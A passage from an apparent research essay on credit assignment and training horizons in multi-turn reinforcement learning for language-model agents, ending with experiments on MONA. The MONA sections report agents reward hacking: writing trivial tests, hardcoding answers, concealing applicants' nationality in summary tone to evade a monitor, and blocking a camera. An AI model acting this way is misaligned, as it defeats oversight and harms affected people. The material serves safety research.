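This may not show that short horizons reduce capability, because the limit controls how much work the agent can do as well as how far back the final score reaches. If a question takes seven searches, an agent limited to five will fail however well it searches. The reward curves compare the runs under their own limits, so the runs with more turns also had more test-time compute to find the answer. *AgentGym-RL* found that untrained models also scored higher when allowed more turns, up to a point.

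The headline results don't isolate the effect of the horizon either, because they compare a trained model with an untrained one. The staged method raised a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model's average score by 33.65 points over 27 tasks in five environments. On the search questions, its score rose from 18.8 to 38.2, against 49.5 for OpenAI's o3. Most of the gain could have come from reinforcement learning with almost any horizon.

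Starting with short tasks helps because a model that succeeds at them is more likely to succeed at long ones. *h1* (2025) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of grade-school mathematics problems, one chain length at a time from short to long, and scoring only the final answer. A model that solves each problem 70% of the time completes a chain of eight about 6% of the time. If training on shorter chains first raises its success rate on each problem to 95%, it completes 66% of those chains and gets the reward often enough to learn from it.

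Under the paper's assumptions, the amount of training needed grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly on long chains, but only polynomially with the staged approach, much as it would with a reward at every step. This suggests that staged outcome rewards and good step scores are two solutions to the same problem, so a developer could choose between them based on which feedback is easier to get.

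The benefit of longer episodes also varies with the task. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with several fixed turn limits and kept the other training settings the same. With a limit of 20 turns, noisy credit assignment slowed learning, and the agents recovered only after several rounds of training. The agents with long episodes eventually outperformed the others on a site-management system that required a lot of exploration, but the limit made very little difference on a simpler discussion forum.

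These collapses do not establish a general law. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that noise in outcome-based training depends on the baseline and on how the attempts vary, so no fixed multiplier applies to each extra step. In another agent-training study, agents similarly failed by settling into repetitive, safe behaviour, which the survey treats as a finding from that study rather than a scaling law. Alibaba's four-hour training runs show that developers can keep much longer episodes stable, although with far larger models.

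### Kevin and a discount factor of 0.4

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful numbers of these experiments. It trained a model to write kernels, small programs that run a calculation on a graphics chip. Engineers usually write a kernel, run it, and use the errors or timings to revise it. *Kevin* compared training on one attempt at a kernel with training on a sequence of four, where the model saw the results of each attempt before making the next.

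Both versions started from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and used 180 training tasks. In each task the model gets a reference program and has to write a faster one that produces the same output. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.3 + (reference time ÷ kernel time).

A correct kernel as fast as the reference therefore scores 1.3.

In single-turn training, the model wrote 16 kernels per task and the algorithm compared their scores. The reward stopped rising after 50 steps. Many kernels needed only one small fix to work but still scored 0, and the model converged on safe kernels that ran correctly but slowly. In multi-turn training, it made 16 attempts per task with four turns each, and the reward rose steadily over 40 steps. The team then tested both models on 100 new tasks.

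| Test result | Base model | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct kernel, 16 attempts of 8 turns | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| Speed of the best kernel, same test | 0.53× | 0.85× | 1.10× |
| Speed reached by an average attempt, same test | 0.08× | 0.35× | 0.40× |
| Speed of the best kernel, 128 attempts of 1 turn | 0.42× | 0.70× | 0.65× |

Speeds are averages relative to the reference program, and a task without a correct kernel counts as 0.

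Single-turn training produced the whole gain in correctness, 0.32 of the 0.57 gain in the speed of the best kernel, and 0.27 of the 0.32 gain in the speed of an average attempt. So the advantage of multi-turn training was mostly in its best results. The multi-turn model more often tried aggressive optimisations that took several turns to work, and it reached at least 1.5 times the reference speed on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the single-turn model. When both models had only one turn per attempt, the single-turn model's best kernels were slightly faster.

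For the reward, Baronio and colleagues first considered two simple rules. One gave each turn only its own kernel's score, which is myopic training as defined here. The other gave every turn the best score in the attempt. They rejected the myopic rule because it failed to reward early, poor kernels that led to good ones later. They rejected the other because it ignored what each turn had contributed and used the samples inefficiently. Their compromise gave each turn its own score plus discounted later scores. With the discount factor they chose, 0.4, the reward for turn t is

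R_t = r_t + 0.4r_{t+1} + 0.16r_{t+2} + 0.064r_{t+3},

where r is a kernel's score and the sum stops at the fourth turn.

If all four kernels score the same, the first turn's own score makes up 62% of its reward. The next kernel contributes 25% and the last two together 14%. That is a fairly myopic setting, and it limits which sacrifices pay. Suppose the model can either write a safe kernel that scores s on every turn, or begin with a failure that scores 0 and then score x on each of the other three. The failed start earns more credit only if

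0.624x > 1.624s,

or x greater than about 2.6 times s. At a discount factor of 0.8, x would need to be only 1.5 times s. At 0, no later success could justify the failed start.

Later turns contributed substantially to the test results. With 128 kernels in both cases, the multi-turn model's best speed rose from 0.65 to 1.10 when it had eight turns per attempt instead of one. But in training, each later turn also received credit directly for its own kernel, and the discount factor determined only how much of that credit earlier turns shared. A small share, mostly from the next turn, was apparently enough.

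The choice of 0.4 as the discount factor is also limited evidence of how much early turns influence later ones. The team tried only two values, 0.4 and 0.8, each with two ways of combining scores, which were adding them up or taking the largest after discounting. Adding with 0.4 improved most over eight test turns, despite a worse first turn. Taking the largest with 0.8 did better when there were fewer turns. A low discount factor also reduces noise from later kernels that the first turn did little to cause, the same benefit Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found when planners had little data. Adding with 0.4 was therefore the best of four training signals for a small run, and the influence of early turns on later ones may have been larger than 0.4. The team did not have the computing power to vary the number of training turns.

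The single-turn and multi-turn models differed in more than their training horizon, so the gap between 0.85 and 1.10 doesn't isolate the effect of myopia either. The single-turn model had never practised repairing a kernel from error messages, and it learned from 16 kernels per task at each step, while the multi-turn model learned from 64. The missing comparison is a model trained on all four turns with the discount factor set to 0. Baronio and colleagues describe the flaw in that setting but give no test scores for it, although running it would have meant changing only one number in their code.

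Until someone does, the 0.25 difference in best speed is best read as the combined effect of practice, extra samples and longer credit. I would expect the practice to account for a good part of it, because

 the single-turn model is slightly ahead when there is nothing to repair and falls behind only when there is.

Multi-turn training doesn't always help. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, compared single-turn training with three multi-turn methods on reasoning problems. The single-turn models did well in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, while the multi-turn models became markedly worse at answering in one turn. The results probably differ from Kevin's because running a kernel produces error messages and timings that the model could not have known beforehand, whereas a reasoning problem provides all the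 information at the start and basic feedback adds little.

### Step-by-step training from expert plans

In kernel writing, scoring the immediate result was a poor guide because a failed kernel could be a good start. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a step score without that defect in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Robotouille, a benchmark of planning tasks in a simulated kitchen, and gave actions no credit for later rewards.

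They began with expert trajectories, each a record of the shortest successful way to complete a task. They cut these into separate training examples. In each one, the model sees the situation at some point in the task and chooses the next action, and its reward is

r(s, a) = 1 if a is the expert's action in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Each training episode ends after the model answers a single situation. GRPO compares the model's answers to that situation, so this is a bandit problem like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The trained model completed 70% of the long tasks, including ones of more than 30 steps, and did better than untuned or larger baseline models of up to 14 billion parameters.

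The long-range information came from the expert trajectories. A person or program had already worked out the shortest successful plan before training began, so the model never had to discover from a final result which steps mattered. Fetching a pan, for example, earns a reward of 1 because the expert uses the pan later, even though nothing useful has happened yet. The reward for the present step therefore includes information about the distant future, as an ideal form of the approval used in MONA would.

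Hu and colleagues show how step accuracy turns into success on the whole task. Let P_t be the chance of finishing in the fewest possible steps from step t. Then

P_t = E[r(s_t, a_t) × P_{t+1}].

A step that departs from the expert's plan has r = 0, so the agent can no longer finish in the minimum time. When a step follows the plan, the chance of finishing in the minimum time equals the chance from the next state. Making the expert's action more likely at every step therefore makes the agent more likely to complete the whole plan.

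This works as long as the model also improves in situations that the expert's records don't cover. The 2025 version of the paper assumed that it does, and so proved that training can't lower the chance of success. The version published in 2026 makes a weaker assumption: each new situation resembles a training situation closely enough that the model's action probabilities differ by at most δ. The guarantee becomes

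P_t after training ≥ P_t before training − 4δ(T − t),

where T − t is the number of steps left. With 30 steps left and δ at 0.001, training could lower the chance of success by at most 12 percentage points. Once δ exceeds 1/120, the guarantee is empty. Like the 2eH bound, this one weakens in proportion to the number of remaining steps, and it is a worst case that the actual model evidently did not approach.

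The result shows that a model can learn long tasks without long-horizon credit. It doesn't show that myopic training works as well as long-horizon training, because the main comparison is with larger models. A fair estimate of the difference would need a second 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the same expert information but learned from final success on the same tasks.

The method also needs an expert. In a kitchen with known rules, someone can find the shortest plan, and a model that copies it perfectly can't be improved upon. A developer who wants an agent to find strategies that no expert knows has no expert plans to train it on. Even where experts exist, a task may have several equally good plans. If two steps can be done in either order, the reward is 0 for the order the expert didn't use. Hu and colleagues made sure that each training task had a single shortest plan, and separately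 tested how well the method worked with imperfect examples.

### Sequences of tasks without resets

All of these experiments reset the environment before each new task. A working assistant rarely starts from a clean state, because files, notes and mistakes from earlier tasks remain. Romain Froger and colleagues studied this problem in *No Reset* (2026), which Voss describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). They turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 for assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as this material built up.

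Froger and colleagues then compared ordinary reinforcement learning on separate tasks with what they call sequential reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on whole sequences. Voss reports that sequential training made agents more reliable in continuous sessions, and that the benefit carried over to kinds of task outside the training set. Voss doesn't report the size of these effects, so we can't use them to estimate how much capability agents lose by training on tasks separately.

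Training an agent on tasks in sequence gives it practice at working in the disorder that earlier tasks left behind. It also lengthens the training horizon if a reward for the fifth task counts towards actions in the first. A developer who wants myopic training could keep the practice by running the same sequences but stopping rewards from counting towards actions in earlier tasks, or even earlier turns.

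A robotics experiment gives some idea of what practice alone might explain. *CRONOS* (2026) trained two robot-control models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, resetting the scene either every 80 steps or every 320, then tested them on four tasks in a row without a break. Both kinds of training did about equally well on the first task. On the second, for sequences seen in training, fewer resets raised OpenVLA's success rate from 26% to 40% and SpatialVLA's from 18% to 33%. On the fourth, fewer resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. The trend was similar for sequences not seen in training.

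Practice would produce this pattern. A robot trained with frequent resets has mostly seen tidy scenes and few that it has already disturbed, so it should fall behind only from the second task on. Longer credit could also produce the pattern if it taught the robot to leave the scene in a convenient state. A team could tell the two explanations apart by starting the robots in scenes that another robot had left untidy. Any gap that remained would have to come from how well the robots cope with disorder, since they had no earlier task in which to prevent it.

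Credit across tasks matters more clearly when an agent writes notes for its own later use. Yanxi Chen (2026) and six co-authors train language models on long sequences that alternate between solving a task and updating the agent's notes about its environment. A note written after one task can only help with later ones, so training that ends credit at each task does not reward good notes unless an overseer rates them directly. An overseer can probably judge whether a note about a file's location is accurate, but will find it harder to guess which of fifty accurate notes the agent will need next week.

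### Practice without long-horizon credit

An experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) comes close to comparing copies A and B. It used the same Qwen3-1.7B model as Kim and colleagues and trained it by supervised learning, in which the model learns to copy the correct action at each step and nothing that happens later affects the credit for that action. After training on 4-step tasks, the model completed every 4-step test task, but only 25% of the 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks.

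To find out why the model failed, the researchers gave it correct earlier steps and asked for the next action. Its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in the 8-step tasks and 50.4% in the 16-step tasks. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the remaining four steps of an 8-step task is 22%, close to the observed 25%, and the chance of completing the remaining twelve steps of a 16-step task is about 0.03%. The model had mastered the first four steps but had never practised the situations that followed.

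Training on tasks as long as the test tasks changed the result, even though the supervision was of the same kind and there was still no long-horizon credit. The longer tasks also accumulated more and larger files, so the model may have needed practice with the files rather than with the number of steps. In either case, a developer using myopic training could get this benefit.

Training on longer examples can also teach bad habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on example attempts of different maximum lengths. The longest examples taught an agent to keep going after a setback, which helped on tasks that required recovery. But on easier tasks, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. On one task, it succeeded in three of eight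 attempts and averaged 23 rounds of commands, while an agent trained on examples half as long succeeded in five of eight and averaged 13. Eight attempts are too few to establish the size of the difference, but the transcripts show how it arises.

| Study | What the team compared | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The same kind of task with more or fewer actions | Reach of credit rose with task length | Long training collapsed; larger actions and subgoals repaired it |
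| *AgentGym-RL* | Limits of 5 or 10 turns, or a rising limit | Work the agent could do in an attempt | 10 turns unstable, 5 soon at a ceiling, rising limit best |
| Baronio and colleagues | One training turn or four, with a discount factor of 0.4 | Practice with feedback, kernels per task | Equal correctness; best kernels 1.10× against 0.85× |
| Hu and colleagues | Myopic training on expert plans against larger models | Model size and expert information | 70% success on long tasks |
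| Froger and colleagues, reported by Voss | Task sequences without resets or separate tasks | State of the environment at each task's start | More reliable in continuous sessions |

The experiments consistently show that starting a small model on long episodes with only a final score works poorly. Shorter episodes, subgoals and step scores all made learning easier, which fits the move towards denser feedback that Chen and colleagues found in their survey. None of the five designs showed a model trained on full-length episodes with accurate step scores performing worse than one trained on outcomes.

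The results conflict on whether short training is enough. Kim and colleagues' models carried their skill from short puzzles to long ones, while agents trained on separate tasks did badly in Froger and colleagues' sequences, and the 4-step model failed at 16 steps. The results probably differ because the later steps differ. A Sudoku grid shows everything the player needs, and filling another cell takes no new skill. Late in a long working session, an agent has to deal with old files, outdated notes and errors that never occurred at the start. Short training therefore seems to carry over when a longer task only adds steps of the same kind. Practice on long tasks matters most when the later steps pose new problems, but even then it doesn't require long-horizon credit.

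Baronio and colleagues and Hu and colleagues do disagree about whether an action needs credit for later rewards. Kernel writing seemed to need some reward from later turns, while kitchen planning needed none. But the kernel score measured only how well the current code ran, whereas the kitchen score measured whether an action led towards the goal. If an overseer could recognise a promising design in a broken kernel, kernel writing might not need later rewards either. Nobody has shown that an overseer can do this reliably, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* also raises the question of how much of the skill was already in the base model.

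## What multi-turn reinforcement learning adds to a base model

A trained agent may complete more long tasks because it makes better decisions at each step, or because it keeps a long sequence of decisions on track better. Feedback on single steps could plausibly teach the first skill. The second seems more likely to need credit from later turns, so it matters more for judging what myopic training misses. Several teams have looked for the source of the gains by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

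### Making existing answers more likely

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more often. Their test, Pass@K, samples K answers to each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

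Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its Pass@1 on that problem is 1% but its Pass@256 is 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while Pass@K with a large K gives a rough idea of what the model can do at all.

In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than their base models when K, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but fewer once K reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at K = 128. In another run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

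Training can raise a model's average Pass@1 while lowering its average Pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average Pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but average Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning by that measure.

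Later work suggests that the fall at large K comes partly from which problems developers train on. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has a Pass@256 of nearly 100% on it. More training on that problem can hardly raise the figure, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. During training, some problems that their base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves.

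Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. This method raised average Pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so we can't attribute the whole gain to reinforcement learning.

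In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves a precise version of the trade-off for a model that chooses among fixed strategies. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any training that raises Pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. The theorem doesn't cover training that improves the strategies themselves, which Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) observed in *Select and Improve*. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles of two to five steps by working forwards, backwards or both ways, then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles of six to nine steps. Models taught both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95%, while those taught only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Reinforcement learning extended the methods already taught to longer puzzles but produced no new ones.

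### Counting turns as well as attempts

All of these models answered in a single turn, and Yue and colleagues named the lack of multi-turn interaction as one possible reason they saw no new abilities. More attempts can't always replace more turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film and then for the director. If it doesn't already know the answer and can search only once per attempt, repeated attempts won't help much.

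In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each is limited to T turns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 search questions and tested it on 100 that needed two dependent searches. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. With one attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3% for the base model.

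The evidence that training expanded what the model can solve is tentative. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. If the two models were equally able, a split at least that favourable to the trained model would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A version saved 150 updates earlier solved only 78 questions.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions. This myopically trained copy solved only 73 of the dependent questions. But it had seen just one expert solution per question, and the variety of its searches fell by almost two-thirds. On questions with two independent searches, it solved 85, about the same as the reinforcement-learning model's 86, and 40% of its single attempts succeeded, compared with 28% for the reinforcement-learning model. The narrow set of examples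 may therefore explain its losses better than short-range credit does.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (November 2026), applies the same measure to more kinds of task. In its coding task, the model submits a program, sees which tests failed and revises it. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The other main tasks involve calling software tools and querying a database. Training rewarded only final success. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as K rose to 128.

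The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows the share of tasks the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task and full turn limit | Base, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 turns | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
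| Tool use, 24 turns | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries, 10 turns | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

On coding, the trained model with 8 billion parameters was 11 points behind when allowed a quarter of the turns and 10 points ahead when allowed all of them. Some FrozenLake grids are impossible to cross in so few moves, but a model can in principle solve any coding task with its first submission, so impossible tasks can't explain the reversal on coding.

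The results at large K may conflict less with those of Yue and colleagues than they appear to, because on long tasks an apparent new ability may just be greater reliability. If a task needs 50 suitable actions in a row, and training raises the chance of each from 80% to 90%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from about 0.2% to 48%. The base model could already take every one of those actions, but it would need tens of thousands of attempts to get all 50 right in a row.

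### Single steps and recovery from errors

Zhu and colleagues found that training doesn't improve every step, contrary to what that example assumes. They collected situations from the middle of attempts, half from the base model and half from the trained one, and had each model propose 16 next actions in every situation. They scored coding actions by the share of tests the program passed, and FrozenLake actions by their exact optimal value Q*, calculated with a discount factor of 0.95. On average, the trained model's actions scored better than the base model's in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake ones.

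During training on the coding task, average task reward rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. The team measured step scores on the same 512 situations throughout, so the fall didn't come from the model reaching harder situations.

These scores may make the trained model's steps look worse than they were. A program that fails can still lead to a better one, as in the kernel-writing experiment. In FrozenLake, discounting lowers a route's score by about 10% if it takes two extra moves. The final reward didn't penalise extra moves within the limit, so the trained model may have learned to take longer routes.

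After an error, the comparison reversed, and the trained model chose the better action in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake ones. When both models continued from the same error, the trained model finished 38.5% of coding tasks against the base model's 22.9%, and 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks against 38.6%. Its step scores also tended to be worse than the base model's early in an attempt and better later.

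The team created these errors artificially. In coding, a smaller model damaged the program until it passed fewer tests, and in FrozenLake, a random move took the agent further from the goal. Agents' own mistakes might be harder to notice. The team also gathered 191 attempts in which one of the two models had made a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the errors being artificial.

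Zhu and colleagues also suggest, based on probabilities from a set of command-line tasks, that training mainly improves how the model combines plausible actions into long sequences. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, but it gave the trained model's successful attempts a far lower total probability than the trained model did. This evidence is weaker, because a model on average gives its own output a higher probability than another model does, and small differences add up over thousands of tokens. The totals also included the models' written reasoning, while the figures for single actions did not. The results confirm that the two models behave differently over a whole attempt, but they don't show that the trained model behaves better.

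### Why recovery matters over 100 steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task unless the agent repairs it. An agent that never repairs errors succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If a model repairs two thirds of its errors, the chance of a fatal error falls to a third of a percent per step and its success rate rises to about 72%, even though its ordinary steps are no better than before.

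Single steps can even be somewhat worse. If training raises the error rate to 1.2% but the agent still repairs two thirds of its errors, it succeeds 67% of the time. But repairs take extra turns. If the turn limit leaves no room for them, the same agent succeeds only 30% of the time, compared with 37% for the agent that made fewer errors. This reproduces the paper's main pattern, in which single steps are weaker but the agent succeeds more often with plenty of turns and less often with few.

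A repair rate of two thirds is optimistic for the models in the study. If the agent had only one chance to correct each error, the correction rates from the tool-use test would raise success from 48% to 56% at the original 1% error rate.

The ability to recover also doesn't help when an error can't be undone. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in three simple games. In one, the agent shortens a list by deleting items and can't put any back, so one wrong deletion ruins the task. In another, it searches a tree, and opening the wrong branch wastes only a turn. The models chose a correct action at most steps but still completed few of the long tasks, which suggests that small error rates compounded.

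Rakhsha and colleagues tested which skills were holding the agents back by giving them perfect help with one or more of them: the next subtask of an optimal plan, an exact description of the current state, or a history without irrelevant material. Help with planning improved results most consistently, while the value of the other kinds depended on the game and the model. Better planning could therefore matter as much as better recovery, especially where mistakes are permanent. But the agents received this help during the test, so the study doesn't show what kind of training would teach an agent to plan.

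### What better step scores changed

If training on final rewards leaves individual steps weak, scoring each step directly might help. Zhu and colleagues tried this in FrozenLake with exact Q* values, which in theory let a myopic agent act optimally, and performance recovered under tight turn limits. GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, also worked. With a quarter of the turns, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 28.7% to 38.4%.

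In the tool-use task, where no exact step scores exist, GiGPO reached only 3.4% with a quarter of the turns, against 2.5% for ordinary training. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, did not give consistently useful feedback when it rated each action from 0 to 10. A FrozenLake grid is small enough for a program to calculate the value of every move. This isn't possible for most realistic tasks, so the success in FrozenLake is weak evidence of how well an overseer's ratings would work elsewhere.

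GiGPO still passes credit back from the final result, so the improvement came from more detailed feedback within long-horizon training. These experiments therefore don't show that a shorter training horizon is enough.

Another remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the single final reward but varies the turn limit across training tasks, from a tenth of the full limit to the full limit. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model's coding score rose from 29.2% to 38.1%, above the base model's 34.0%, and its score with all ten turns was also slightly higher. Single-step quality no longer fell during training, so long-horizon credit doesn't have to weaken individual decisions. The earlier decline more likely came from always allowing plenty of turns in training, because the model then loses nothing by fixing a mistake later instead of avoiding it.

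### The missing myopic model

Most of these results come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on a handful of benchmarks, and much larger models may make different errors. Both starting models were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which, according to Rakhsha and colleagues, had already been trained on multi-turn interaction during earlier reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore probably shows the effect of giving more of this training to models that have already had some.

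More importantly, Zhu and colleagues compared the trained models with their own starting points, not with models trained myopically on the same tasks. Practice on those tasks might have taught some error recovery even under myopic training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to the missing comparison. It reports that models trained on single operations did poorly on sequences of them, but those models had no practice with sequences.

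A myopic model might be able to learn to recover from errors. In coding, the trained model's repairs were better by the step score, which counts the tests that the current program passes, so a developer could reward such repairs immediately, without credit from later turns. It would be harder to reward an early choice that makes later errors easier to fix, such as writing simple code, because its benefit might not appear in any test until something goes wrong.

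## Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

Zhu and colleagues lacked a matched myopic model, but Farquhar and colleagues trained such models for a few small tasks. They trained agents in pairs that received identical scores at every step and differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier actions. They trained the myopic agent in each pair with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the main attempt so far to keep training myopic while still getting agents to work towards distant results.

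### How MONA assigns credit

A MONA agent works through whole episodes, just as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step it may earn an immediate reward r from the environment, and an overseer adds a far-sighted approval score A. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i)r_T,

while MONA credits it with

r_i + A_i

and nothing else. To do this, the team collected complete attempts, cut each one into one-step episodes, added the approval and ran a standard training algorithm on the pieces. MONA therefore keeps the practice on whole tasks and drops only the long-horizon credit.

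The overseer has to judge the action without observing its consequences. The judgement can come from human ratings, a model trained on such ratings, an AI judge with written principles, or even a research project on the likely consequences. The agent may also argue for its action first, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step. Shah, in the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post about the work, recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent also see the immediate result of each step, such as the page that a click opens. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

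A MONA agent can outperform the expert whose judgment it learns from. Suppose an expert usually opens with move X and then succeeds 60% of the time, but would succeed 70% after move Y. If the approval scores accurately predict how the expert would do from each position, the agent learns to play Y, whereas an agent that imitates the expert learns X. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with such scores the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

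### Tests and code

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a simple programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code. Another copy of Gemini scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

The score for the tests has a weight of 0.1. Suppose varied tests and trivial ones both score 0.9, but the code passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Without discounting or the length penalty, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.79 for varied tests and 1.09 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.09 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by writing easier tests.

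After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was given a problem that required a sorted list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the reward used in training but higher on separate tests that neither agent had written.

The overseer never rewarded test coverage, so the variety in the MONA agent's tests probably came from the starting model's habits. The team had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve. Some of MONA's progress may therefore have come from recovering skills that this instruction had suppressed, so the experiment is weak evidence that myopic training can teach new ones.

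In some cases the MONA agent wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Myopic credit does not discourage a hack that fits into one step, but the length penalty outweighed the reward from this one.

### Loan decisions

In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The team invented the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is

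0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored close to 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, it described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the agent warned of an extremely low margin. Changing the nationality this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's score of about 0.4.

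In checks added about three months after first publishing the work, the team gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a copy of Gemini that had received no training on the task. Early in training, this copy decided nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was only exploiting how any reader would react to a gloomy summary. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that training had taught it to coordinate its two steps. The team also found that they had once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, and the agent had still hidden it. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start, so pressure from the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

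### A camera and two boxes

The third setting is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so the agent can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The approval scores came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly in the intended way.

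*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact results from the team's released data for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera to score twice and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

| Setting | Method | Score used in training | Intended performance | Reward hacking |
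|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Ordinary | Higher | Worse on separate tests | Trivial tests |
| Tests and code | MONA | Lower | Better on separate tests | No trivial-test strategy |
| Loans | Ordinary | Close to 1 | Decisions depend on nationality | Nationality hidden in tone |
| Loans | MONA | About 0.4 | About the best possible without nationality | No sign of it |
| Camera | Ordinary | Nearly 2 when it hacks | 7.7% of attempts | 91.5% of attempts |
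| Camera | MONA | Nearly 1 when it succeeds | 99.9% of attempts | 0% of attempts |

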